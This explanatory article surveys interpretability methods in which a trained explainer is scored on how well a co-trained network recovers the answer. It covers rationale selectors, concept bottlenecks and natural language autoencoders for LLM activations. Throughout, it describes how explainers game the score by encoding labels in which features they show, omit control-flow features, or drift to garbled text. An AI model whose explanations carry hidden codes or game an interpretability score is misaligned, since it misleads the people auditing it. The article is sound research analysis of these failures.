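# What happens when an explainer model is trained against an interpretability score

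## How an explainer is trained on a score

Interpretability research tries to explain why an AI system produces the outputs it does. Some methods derive the explanation from a formula or from a search over the system's behaviour. In others, researchers train a separate model, called an *explainer*, to produce explanations that do well on a numerical score. A common score measures how well another model can recover the answer from the explanation alone. This score is easy to compute, and nobody has to judge explanations by hand. But it does not constrain how the explanation conveys the answer. Since 2019, several groups have reported explainers that convey the answer through their choice of what to show, while the content they show explains little.

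*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) isolates the problem in a toy case. Each text has a label, 0 or 1, that the text fully determines. An explainer reads the whole text and shows a small part of it to a second model, which must predict the label. The explainer shows only the first word if the label is 0 and only the last word if it is 1, so the second model can get every label right from the word's position alone. This explanation gets a nearly perfect score because it is one word long and leads to no errors. But a person who is shown "the" as the reason a review is negative learns nothing about what made it negative.

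### Selector, mask and predictor

The explainer in the toy case is a *selector*, a model that takes the whole input and picks the part to show. That part is the *rationale*. Technically the selector outputs a mask, a string of zeros and ones with one entry for each word, pixel or other feature. Features marked 1 stay visible, and a blank symbol or a zero replaces the rest. A *predictor* then receives the masked input and returns a probability for each label. (Papers on text often call the selector a "generator", and some call the predictor an "encoder".)

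Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the objective behind several popular methods as

$$\max_{\beta,\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_{\mathrm{sel}}(s\mid x;\beta)}\big[\log q_{\mathrm{pred}}(y\mid m(x,s);\theta)-\lambda R(s)\big]$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the label, *s* the mask and *m(x,s)* the masked input, while β and θ are the weights of the selector and the predictor. The first term in the brackets is the log-probability that the predictor gives to the right label. Its best value is zero, which it reaches when the predictor is certain and correct. *R(s)* measures the size of the selection, in the simplest case by counting the visible features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, the selector could score well by showing everything. *Joint training* adjusts β and θ together on this one quantity, so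 each network adapts to the other.

In the toy case, the predictor gives the correct label probability 1, so the first term of the formula is zero. The one visible word subtracts λ, for a total of −λ. A selector that shows the words "pretty gross", paired with a predictor that infers the label from them perfectly, scores −2λ. For any positive λ, the positional code therefore scores higher than the phrase whose meaning indicates the label.

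Gradients cannot pass directly through a discrete choice such as a mask. One workaround is to sample a few masks, score each, and shift the selector's probabilities towards the masks that scored well, as in reinforcement learning. Another is to let gradients through by replacing the mask's exact zeros and ones during training with values close to zero or one, usually using the Gumbel-softmax relaxation.

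### Why researchers wanted trained selectors

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, worked with about 1.5 million online beer reviews whose writers had also rated aspects such as appearance, smell and palate. Their predictor estimates a rating from the words that the selector leaves visible. The cost is the squared error of that estimate plus a penalty on the selection:

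$$\Omega(z)=\lambda_1\lVert z\rVert+\lambda_2\sum_t\lvert z_t-z_{t-1}\rvert$$

Here *z* is the mask. The first part of the penalty increases with every selected word. The second increases with every switch between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered fragments. The ratings were the only supervision, so no annotator had to mark rationales for training, which takes much more work than labelling a document.

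The test set was close to 1,000 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect that each sentence discusses. Of the words that the selector picked to justify the appearance rating, 96% were in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based baseline and 38% for a simpler linear classifier, each selecting about as many words. These figures show that the selector finds the right topic, but they don't show whether the chosen words express the reviewer's judgment, because an "is" or a "the" in the right sentence counts as a hit. Yu and colleagues later described the data as relatively easy because each aspect is often covered by a single, clearly positive or negative sentence.

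*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) applies the same approach to models that already exist. Its method, L2X, selects a fixed number *k* of features to maximise the mutual information between those features and the output of the model under study. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Computing it exactly is infeasible here, so L2X trains a predictor whose average log-probability gives a lower bound (up to a constant), and adjusts the selector and predictor together to raise that bound. L2X therefore uses the same joint objective, but it fixes the number of features at *k* instead of penalising each one selected, and it uses Gumbel-softmax to pass gradients through the selection step.

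To explain a classifier of film reviews, L2X picked ten words from each review. When Chen and colleagues gave the classifier only those ten words, it reached the same verdict as on the full review more than 90% of the time. The classifier had not been trained alongside the selector, so it could not have learned a code from it. This is fairly good evidence that, for this task, the words themselves carried the sentiment. Joint training allows the failure seen in the toy example but does not necessarily produce it in every run.

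L2X shows the same number of features for every input, even though some inputs are simpler than others. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary. Its selector gives each feature its own probability of being visible, and a penalty on the number of visible features keeps the selection small. INVASE trains by sampling masks, which makes the gradients noisy, so it adds a baseline network that predicts the label from the complete input. Training compares the predictor's result with the baseline's, a method known as actor-critic training. Jethani and colleagues point out that the baseline steadies the gradient but does not change the objective for the selector and predictor.

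Much of the appeal of a trained selector was speed. LIME and Kernel SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, explain one prediction by running the model on thousands of altered versions of the input. A trained selector needs a single pass through one network. Training it takes computation up front, but each explanation afterward takes very little, which matters when there are thousands of predictions to explain.

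The other attraction of a hard mask was that the predictor never receives the hidden words, so they cannot influence what it does. An attention map or a gradient, by contrast, may highlight some words while the model still uses all of them. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked rationales, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) described hard selection as "by construction providing faithful explanations". They computed faithfulness metrics for models that assign soft importance scores, but for hard selectors they reported only agreement with human annotations, reasoning that the snippets the predictor used were already known.

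### Why the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers the predictor but not the selector, which also helps produce the answer and takes the whole text as input. A hidden word can alter the prediction by changing which other words the selector makes visible. In the toy case, every clue in the text influences the output this way.

Suppose about half of all texts that begin with "the" have label 0, so the word is no evidence of the label. But the selector shows the first word only when the label is 0. The predictor trains only on inputs masked by this selector, so it learns to associate a visible first word with label 0. The literature calls this *encoding* when the choice of which inputs to show reveals more about the answer than their values do, and work on text calls such cases *degeneration*.

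The derivation of L2X leaves room for such a code. Its lower bound uses a separate conditional distribution of the output for every possible subset of features, and none of these distributions has to match what the same values would imply if the subset had been chosen at random. In practice a single network approximates all of them, but it receives zeros in place of the hidden features, so it can still tell the subsets apart. The beer reviews average 145 words, so an explainer that shows one word has about 145 choices, and it needs only two to encode a yes-or-no label.

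Yu and colleagues say the trouble can arise only if the selector has enough capacity to guess the label accurately by itself. They also show which words trained systems selected from a review complaining that a beer "looks pretty gross, actually, like swamp water". Their run of the 2016 method selected "really cloudy lots", "yellow", "no" and "no". A variant that gave the selector a predicted label as an extra input selected ". looks", "no" and "no". One example cannot show how common the pattern is, and "really cloudy" is a reasonable complaint about a beer. But the selector drifted away from informative words when it had a label to work from, as the analysis predicts.

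### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The joint objective rewards *sufficiency*, meaning how well the answer follows from the explanation alone. Yu and colleagues define a perfectly sufficient rationale *R* as one that supports the same prediction as the full text *X*:

$$p(Y\mid R)=p(Y\mid X)$$

They add a requirement of *comprehensiveness*, which concerns the material that the rationale leaves out, written $R^c$:

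$$H(Y\mid R^c)\ge H(Y\mid R)+h$$

*H* stands for entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty, and *h* is a margin. The condition means that someone with only the leftover words should be clearly less sure of the label than someone with the rationale. They also want the rationale to be compact, with few words in few separate pieces.

The toy rationale is sufficient and as compact as possible, but it isn't comprehensive. A scathing review is just as scathing without its first word, so the remaining words still predict the label very well. The standard joint objective has no term for the remaining words, so it doesn't penalize this failure.

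DeYoung and colleagues turned the two ideas into numbers that one can compute for any classifier *m*. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label *j* on the full input *x*, and let *r* be the rationale. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the input without the rationale. Suppose the classifier is 90% confident on a full review, 85% confident on the rationale alone and 30% confident on the rest. Sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness 0.60. Both are good results, since on this definition a *low* sufficiency value means that little was lost.

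Much depends on the choice of *m*. A predictor trained together with the selector can use any code the two have developed, in which case its high confidence is weak evidence about the visible words. A classifier trained only on complete texts has learned no such code, but a few isolated words are unlike anything in its training data. Jethani and colleagues object to that option too, because a model's output on such unfamiliar inputs may mean very little.

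### What the explanation is about

*Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) showed that the 2016 text method, L2X and INVASE all fit a single statistical framework. The methods differ in how they draw masks, how they limit the selection, and what they replace hidden features with. They also differ in where the target *y* comes from, and that source determines what the explanation is about.

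If *y* is the recorded label in a dataset, the selector looks for features that predict the actual outcome, so it explains the data. With hospital records, for instance, it would select the measurements that predict a patient's death. If *y* is the output of an existing classifier, the aim is to explain that classifier, including its mistakes. Senetaire and colleagues call the first regime In-Situ and the second Post-Hoc. Readers can easily mistake an In-Situ explanation for a Post-Hoc one, and think they have learned what the hospital's model relies on when they have learned what predicts death.

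Post-hoc training often adds a step between the explanation and the classifier being explained. L2X, for example, trains a new predictor to imitate the classifier from masked inputs. The classifier supplies the training targets but does not process the masked inputs. The selector and predictor could therefore share a code that reproduces all the classifier's outputs without reflecting how the classifier computes them.

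In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation. They suggest that if the explanation is unfaithful, its persuasiveness may make this the worst case.

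They also describe an imaginary system similar to the toy case. It highlights random content words when the model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights than without them, because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers. But the highlights are unrelated to how the model decides. Helping a reader reach the right answer is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, whether the reader is a person or a predictor network.

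The one-word rationale is faithful in a narrow sense, because the predictor used only that word's position. But it is a badly incomplete account of the whole system, because the selector did the classifying and the rationale includes none of the clues the selector used. Jacovi and Goldberg advise verifying claims of "inherent interpretability" like any others, and they prefer degrees of faithfulness to a yes-or-no verdict. Faithfulness is still difficult to measure, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers still rely on proxies with differing assumptions, whose conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

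### Concept bottlenecks

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) proposes explaining predictions with named concepts instead of parts of the input. One network takes an image and predicts concepts that people have defined in advance, such as the colour of a bird's wing. Another network predicts the label from those concepts alone. The design is meant to provide a guarantee much like that of hard selection, since the image can affect the label only through the named concepts. A user can also correct a wrong concept and get a new prediction.

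The networks can be trained in three ways. In independent training, the label network learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, the concept network learns first, and the label network then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both learn at once on a combined loss, where λ is the weight on concept accuracy. As λ approaches zero, the system becomes an ordinary network that is no longer trained to predict the concepts. On one of the two tasks that Koh and colleagues report, joint training had an error of 0.199, compared with 0.240 for independent training and 0.243 for sequential training. On the other task, it tied with sequential training.

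Part of such a gain may come from information unrelated to the concepts' meaning. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) compared single-concept models with an oracle that predicts the label from the concept's true value. Models with independent or sequential training performed about as well as the oracle, but the jointly trained model appeared to use information about the label beyond the concept itself. This kind of leak can happen because concept predictions are usually scores between 0 and 1. A person would read both 0.91 and 0.97 as "yes", but a label network can treat them differently.

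This leak occurs even though human annotations train the concept network directly, a safeguard the selectors described above lack. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) notes that one remedy, independent training, keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, because the label network learns from true values and then has to work with noisy predictions. Sequential training avoids that mismatch and reduces the leak. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists another option, rounding each concept to yes or no, but still treats leakage as a threat to interpretation and to the effect of user corrections.

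### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) describes a more recent method, which explains a language model's internal state in ordinary prose. Anthropic has used the method in auditing its Claude models. A *natural language autoencoder*, or NLA, explains an *activation*, the long list of numbers that a language model computes at one layer while processing one token (a word or piece of a word). The NLA has two parts. A *verbalizer* receives the activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens, and a *reconstructor* estimates the original activation from the description alone.

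Both parts start from copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off after the layer in question. For an activation *h* and a description *z*, the loss is the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The reported score is the fraction of variance explained: 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means perfect reconstruction.

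The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from descriptions to activations. The verbalizer, like a selector, makes discrete choices, in this case of words, so it learns by reinforcement learning. In the published open-model versions, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that let the reconstructor match the activation most closely. A KL penalty, which penalizes a model for drifting from a reference model's way of writing, helps keep the text readable.

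Starting from copies of the model did not work well, because the verbalizer had never received an activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a supervised warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer then learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. After this stage, the pair explained roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

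This setup closely resembles the selectors. A length cap serves the same purpose as the sparsity penalty, and the explanation is scored by what a co-trained network can recover from it. The verbalizer even receives the complete answer as its input, because the answer here is the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the variance explained kept rising.

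The readable style comes largely from the warm start and the KL penalty. Opus 4.5 wrote its summaries from the text snippets without seeing any activations, so the summaries supplied plausible guesses about a model's state, along with biases that the researchers acknowledge they did not study carefully. The summaries' format of short paragraphs under bold headings lasted through the later training. The rise in variance explained means that the descriptions came to carry more information about the activation, as measured by a reconstructor trained on the same verbalizer's output.

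## Proofs that a selection can carry the answer

A verbalizer can write so many descriptions that it is hard to say how much its wording could convey beyond its meaning. A selector outputs only a mask, and we can count the possible masks if we know how many features there are and how many it may select. Each mask can serve as a message to the predictor, whatever the visible features contain.

### Counting the messages

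A choice among *N* options can carry up to log₂ *N* bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. Jethani and colleagues worked with MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. A selector that shows one of the 784 pixels has 784 possible masks, which can carry up to about 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes only about 3.3. The position of a single pixel can therefore encode the digit, even if the pixel belongs to the black background. When they restricted L2X to one pixel, its selector and predictor together classified 96% of the digits correctly, although nobody could recognise a digit from the brightness of one pixel.

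Short texts leave plenty of room as well. There are 4,845 ways to pick four words out of twenty, which amounts to about 12.2 bits. A penalty for scattered words, like the one in the 2016 text method, shrinks this number without closing the channel. If the four words must form one unbroken phrase, 17 selections remain, or about 4.1 bits, and a positive-or-negative label needs only one. In general, a selector that may show at most *n* of *D* features can send

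$$\log_2\sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{D}{i}\ \text{bits.}$$

The sum starts at zero because showing nothing is also a message.

These counts are upper limits on how much information a selection can carry. An honest explainer chooses from the same masks as one that uses a code, so a large capacity doesn't show that an explainer is using a code. Whether training favours a code depends on the objective.

### When the label is certain, one feature is enough

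Jethani and colleagues prove that the selector that maximises the joint objective shows at most one feature of any input (their Lemma 1). The lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label, that there are no more classes than features, and that the penalty rises with every feature shown.

The proof constructs a code that assigns a pixel to each class. For the ten digits, pixel 1 stands for the digit 0, pixel 2 for the digit 1, and so on. The selector identifies the digit from the whole image and shows the assigned pixel, which the predictor maps back to the digit. The prediction is always certain and correct, so the first term of the objective reaches its maximum of zero. A selector that shows two or more features of some images cannot improve on zero and incurs a larger penalty, so it cannot be optimal, however small the penalty per feature. The result is "at most one" because the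 empty mask can stand for one of the classes without a penalty.

The construction needs a predictor that can tell which features are visible, so the proof replaces hidden features with a symbol that no real feature can equal. It also needs a selector that can classify the input by itself, a condition Yu and colleagues identified in 2019. Given both, the lemma rules out every explanation that needs two or more features, including the true one. The one visible feature can still be meaningful, because if a single word really settles the label, showing that word can score as well as showing an arbitrary one.

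The lemma doesn't quite cover L2X, which has no per-feature penalty. If *k* features are enough for an honest selection to determine the label, that selection and a code get the same score. Jethani and colleagues argue that the problem returns when the user looks for the smallest *k* that still predicts well. A code needs fewer features than an honest explanation, so the search tends to end at a value of *k* where only a code can work, as in the example of the one-pixel digits.

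### When the label is uncertain

Most real labels are not certain given the input, so a good predictor has to return probabilities. A mask can encode these too, by standing for an entry in a table of probabilities instead of a class. For a yes-or-no label, a table in steps of one percentage point has 101 entries. In an image of 784 pixels, one visible pixel is enough to identify any of them. In a text of twenty words, 21 masks show at most one word and 211 show at most two, so two words are enough.

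In general, for any finite list of probability predictions, some selector and predictor can reproduce the right entry for every input (Lemma 3). The number of features they need is the smallest *J* for which there are at least as many masks with at most *J* visible features as entries on the list.

This claim is weaker than the one for certain labels, because such a pair exists but need not be the optimum. True probabilities can take infinitely many values, and a finite table has to round them, which usually lowers the prediction score only slightly. Predicting 50% when the true probability is 50.5% lowers it by about 0.00005 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; one bit is about 0.69 nats). Rounding lowers the score more near 0% and 100%. But the smallest penalty per feature that Jethani and colleagues tried in their synthetic experiments was 0.05, a thousand times the loss in this example.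 With penalties that large, a code that selects even one fewer feature will normally score better than an explanation whose probabilities are exact.

### Features that decide which other features matter

The codes described so far show features that may be unrelated to the label. A selector can also show relevant features but omit an essential one. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin is a substance in the blood that indicates heart injury. If its level is abnormal, images of the heart are the best guide to the disease's severity. If it is normal, the pain may come from elsewhere, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. Troponin is a *control-flow feature*, an input that determines which other inputs matter for the answer.

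A selector could read the troponin value and then show only the heart image or only the X-ray. The predictor can infer the troponin result from the kind of image it receives, so it loses no accuracy. A doctor who reads the explanation sees a relevant image but doesn't learn that troponin affected the prediction, although it mattered for every patient.

Lemma 2 covers this case for labels that depend on the input through a decision tree. Control-flow features determine the branch, and the features at the leaf that ends the branch determine the label's probabilities. Each leaf must use a different set of features, though the sets may overlap. In one of the paper's examples, features 1 to 8 matter if feature 11 is zero or more, and features 4 to 10 matter otherwise. According to the lemma, the preferred solution of the joint objective excludes the control-flow features.

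The proof compares two selectors. One shows every feature along the branch, including those that decided the route, and the other shows only the features at the leaf. Each leaf has its own set of features, so the predictor can identify the leaf from the mask. Both selectors therefore allow perfect use of the available information, and their prediction terms are equal. The leaf-only selector has a smaller penalty, so it scores higher.

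This argument requires the sets to differ. If both branches used the same image but read it in opposite ways, showing that image would not reveal which branch applied. The comparison also leaves out every other selector, including pure codes like those in Lemma 1, so the proof establishes that showing the control-flow features is not optimal, but not that showing the leaf is optimal.

### A definition of encoding

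These lemmas describe what an objective rewards. To decide whether a given explainer passes information through its choices, one needs a definition that applies to any explainer, however it came about. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, supply one. They treat an explanation as a pair, made up of the identity of the chosen features and the values of those features. Let *v* be a subset of the features, $x_v$ the values in it, and $E_v$ an indicator that equals 1 when the explainer chooses exactly that subset. The explainer encodes if, for some explanations that occur with positive probability,

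$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a.$$

Knowing that the explainer chose this subset gives information about the label *y* beyond what the values in the subset provide.

Puli and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to two conditions holding together:

$$q(E_v=1\mid x_v=a)\neq 1$$

$$q(y\mid x_v=a,E_v=1)\neq q(y\mid x_v=a,E_v=0)$$

Here *q* is the true distribution of inputs and labels. The top line requires that the visible values do not already determine which subset the explainer would choose. The bottom line requires that the choice is informative about the label. An explainer that always shows the same features does not encode, because its choice is never in doubt and the top condition fails. An explainer that chooses between two features by looking at pure noise satisfies the top condition, but it does not encode either, because its choice is not informative about the label.

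If an explainer does not encode, predicting from the whole explanation is the same as predicting from the visible values. Puli and colleagues call this property "what you see is what you get". It rules out hidden messages, but a selector that gives useless explanations can still satisfy it, such as one that shows the first word of every review.

Other researchers proposed a similar criterion in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024), where a selector has label leakage if knowing that it made the selection changes the probability of a label. The paper also defines feature leakage, in which a mask reveals information about the features it hides. The chest-pain selector has feature leakage too, since anyone who knows its rule and is shown a heart image can tell that the patient's troponin was abnormal.

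### Three ways to encode

Puli and colleagues sort the examples from earlier papers into three types and show how each fits the definition.

In *position-based* encoding, the location of the visible feature stands for the label. Their medical example is an explainer that must justify a diagnosis of pneumonia or a common cold. It processes all the symptoms and test results, then shows the patient's height if pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour if not. Neither feature is evidence of pneumonia, but a predictor that uses this rule does as well as one given the entire record. The one-word reviews and one-pixel digits are also examples of this type.

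*Prediction-based* encoding is harder to notice because the visible feature looks like a sensible reason. The explainer first predicts the likely class, then shows the single feature that most favours it. For the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", it uses the end of the sentence to predict a negative verdict on the film. It then shows "terrible", which on its own suggests a bad review more strongly than "not great" does, even though here it describes the day. If the sentence had ended with "good" instead of "not great", "terrible" would still have been there, but the explainer would not have shown it. The selection therefore carries information about the verdict that the word itself does not. Puli and colleagues prove that this rule encodes under certain conditions on the data, so it need not encode for every dataset.

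In a related result, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that a method that receives the predicted class as an input can make that class look likelier than it is by leaving out features that don't support it. Suppose that one test result points to pneumonia and another points away from it. An explainer given the answer "pneumonia" can leave out the second result. What it shows is still true and relevant, but a reader who doesn't allow for the omission will be too confident in the diagnosis.

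*Marginal* encoding omits control-flow features, as in the troponin example. The visible values are real evidence, but the explanation leaves out why they are the relevant evidence. This may be the most dangerous type in practice, because a human expert who checks the explanation will find nothing wrong with what it shows.

An explanation can encode the answer even without joint training. Puli and colleagues construct a small attention-based classifier that predicts as well as the data allow, with no selector and no training to produce explanations. They then treat the input with the highest attention weight as the explanation. One input controls which of two others receives the attention, and the resulting explanation encodes the answer.

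### A worked example with three bits

A small example from Puli and colleagues lets us measure the hidden part. The input is three independent fair coin flips, *a*, *b* and *c*, each 0 or 1. If *c* is 1, the label equals *a* with probability 0.9 and is the opposite otherwise. If *c* is 0, the label depends on *b* in the same way. The explainer may show only one feature. It shows *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, so it never shows *c*.

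| *a* | *b* | *c* | Explanation | Probability that the label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | *b* = 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | *a* = 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | *b* = 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | *a* = 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | *b* = 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | *a* = 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | *b* = 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | *a* = 1 | 0.9 |

Suppose the explanation is "*a* = 1". Someone who knows only that *a* is 1 should average the last four rows, which gives a probability of (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.70 that the label is 1. Someone who also knows how the explainer chooses can infer that *c* is 1, which leaves two rows and a probability of 0.90. If the explainer had not chosen *a*, *c* would be 0 and the probability would be 0.50. Both conditions of the definition hold, because the value of *a* does not determine whether the explainer shows it, and the choice changes the probability of the label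 from 0.50 to 0.90.

The figure of 0.70 is the accuracy, over all inputs, of guessing that the label equals *a*. On the inputs where the explainer shows *a*, the same guess is right 90% of the time, because those are the inputs where *a* matters. A naive reader and an informed one therefore make the same guesses and are right equally often. They differ in how confident they should be and in whether they can explain why the guess works.

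The size of the hidden part is the difference between two entropies. Given the value of *a* alone, the odds on the label are 70:30, which gives an entropy of 0.611 nats. Also knowing whether the explainer chose *a* changes the odds to 90:10 (0.325 nats) half the time and 50:50 (0.693 nats) the other half, for an average of 0.509 nats. The choice therefore adds 0.102 nats of information about the label to what the value provides.

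We can also average over only the explanations the explainer gives. The informed reader's forecast of 0.90 then has an average log-probability of −0.325, while the naive forecast of 0.70 scores 0.9 × ln 0.7 + 0.1 × ln 0.3 = −0.441. The gap of 0.116 nats is a little larger than 0.102 because it leaves out the inputs on which the explainer did not choose the feature. With no explanation, the forecast would be 0.50 and score −0.693. The complete explanation therefore improves the informed reader's score by 0.368 nats, and a little under a third of that comes from the choice.

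Suppose there is no noise, so the label equals *b* when *c* is 0 and *a* when *c* is 1. If *a* stays at 0 and *b* stays at 1, changing *c* from 0 to 1 changes the label from 1 to 0 and the explanation from "*b* = 1" to "*a* = 0". A user who sees only the explanations cannot find out that *c* caused the change.

An explainer that showed *c* together with *a* or *b* would reveal everything the label depends on. But with a penalty of λ per feature, its score under the joint objective is −0.325 − 2λ, while the explainer that hides *c* gets −0.325 − λ, as Lemma 2 predicts. A pure code scores higher than both. The last column of the table contains only two probabilities, so a selector can show *a*, whatever its value, when the probability is 0.9 and show nothing when it is 0.1. This shows half a feature on average and scores −0.325 − λ/2. In this example, the joint objective therefore scores an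 explanation with no relevant content higher than one that is half right. Puli and colleagues prove that two other published scores give the explainer that hides *c* their best possible mark.

### How training can get stuck

All of these results concern the best solution of an objective, and training doesn't always find the best solution. The researchers who described the one-word code in 2019 later studied a way for it to fail. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call it *interlocking*. A selector must show one of two sentences, and sentence 1 is the more informative. Suppose that the selector happens to begin by showing only sentence 2. The predictor then learns to read sentence 2 and never practises on sentence 1. If the selector tries sentence 1, the predictor handles it badly and the loss goes up, so the selector returns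 to sentence 2. They illustrate this with a table of payoffs, which both networks share:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector shows sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The best outcome is −1. But at −2 neither network can gain by changing on its own, so the pair can stay there.

Behind this lies a general property of the objective. Let π stand for the selector's probabilities of choosing each sentence, and let the predictor always be the best one for those probabilities:

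$$\mathcal{L}^*(\pi)=\min_{\theta}\mathcal{L}(\pi,\theta)$$

Yu, Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss is concave in π, meaning that its graph lies on or above the straight line joining any two of its points. For any one predictor, the expected loss is a weighted average of its losses on the two sentences, so its graph is a straight line as the weights change. The best predictor's loss at each point is the lowest of these lines, and the minimum of a set of straight lines is always concave. A single predictor used on a mixture of selections therefore cannot do better than separate predictors, each fitted to one selection.

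The table gives an example of how high the barrier can be. If only those two predictors are available, a selector that always shows sentence 2 has a loss of 2. The loss rises to about 7.3 when the selector shows sentence 1 two-thirds of the time, then falls to 1 when it always shows sentence 1. Training that moves downhill in small steps will not cross this barrier. Concavity means that any traps will tend to be at the extremes, where the selector always makes the same kind of choice. It doesn't guarantee a trap, since a concave curve can also slope downward all the way to the better end.

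To provoke the problem in real text, Yu, Zhang and colleagues trained a predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review before joint training began. That sentence is usually about the beer's appearance, while the task was to predict the rating for aroma or palate. Human annotators found the reason for the palate rating in the first sentence in 0.2% of the test reviews. After 10 rounds of this preliminary training, the standard 2016 method went on to select the first sentence in 64% of the palate reviews. After 20 rounds, it did so in all of them, and its accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 83.8% in ordinary training.

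That selector always shows the sentence in the same position in each review, so its choice carries no information and does not count as encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition. The predictor's accuracy comes entirely from the words it is shown. Training has settled in a bad optimum, and a developer might notice because accuracy is lower. When a selector encodes the answer well, accuracy is high, so a developer doesn't get that warning.

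In another test, they placed a comma or a full stop at the start of each review, chosen to match the label in 70%, 75% or 80% of cases. The palate selector chose the first sentence in 24% of reviews when the match rate was 70%, and in all of them when it was 75% or 80%. The punctuation mark is a poor reason for a rating, but it does correlate with the label in the altered data, and a reader can see the mark.

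Both tests were designed to cause interlocking, and the evidence that it happens in ordinary training is more modest. On aroma and palate, the standard method selected sentences about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews during its first seven passes through the data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of interlocking, though an untrained selector could also choose those sentences for other reasons.

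### How a code can begin

The mutual reinforcement that keeps a poor selection in place can also create a code. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a pattern unrelated to the label in the original data, such as a full stop. Nearly every review contains one, so its presence doesn't indicate whether the review is positive. Like the first word in the toy case, it becomes evidence once the selector shows it more often for one label than for the other.

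Suppose that an untrained selector happens to show a full stop in 55% of positive reviews and 45% of negative ones. If the classes are equally common, a review with a visible full stop has a 55% chance of being positive, so the predictor learns to lean slightly towards "positive" when it sees one. Training then rewards the selector for showing full stops in positive reviews and avoiding them in negative ones, which strengthens the correlation and makes the predictor lean further. The process ends in a position-like code, in which the selector must read the sentiment elsewhere in the text to know when to show the full stop. This code hides information and satisfies the definition of encoding. Liu and colleagues give an example, which they describe as cherry-picked, in which the standard method selected only "." from a positive review of a beer's appearance.

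Neither network needs to intend to conceal anything in this process. Each update improves the prediction score, given what the other network currently does. The lemmas don't assume intent either, since they refer only to an objective and its best solutions. Papers in this field sometimes write that the two networks "collude", which describes the result rather than a motive.

Liu and colleagues support their account with an experiment on reviews of beer aroma. They rewarded a selector only for keeping about 10% of the text, not for accurate prediction, so its selections were in effect random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy, while one trained on complete reviews reached about 58% on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned from meaningless patterns.

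The experiment shows how readily a predictor will use such patterns, but it is weaker evidence that selection created a correlation. The predictor reached 95% accuracy on the training reviews and did much worse on reviews it had not seen. A correlation produced by selection should persist in new reviews passed through the same selector. The predictor therefore probably achieved much of its accuracy by memorising individual fragments, not by using a code or hidden information. The 58% may also understate the sentiment in the fragments, since a model trained on complete reviews is poorly prepared for scattered words.

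In a test that bears more directly on trained selectors, Liu and colleagues added an *attacker*, a second selector that searches each review for text that will make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor has come to treat a full stop as positive, the attacker can select the full stop from a negative review. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard method on all three beer datasets. Its success rate fell to around 50% when predictors also learned to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, the remedy Liu and colleagues propose. The high success rate would be expected if the predictors relied on meaningless patterns, but many reviews contain both praise and complaints, and an attacker that selects a sincere compliment from a negative review will also fool a predictor that relies on meaningful text.

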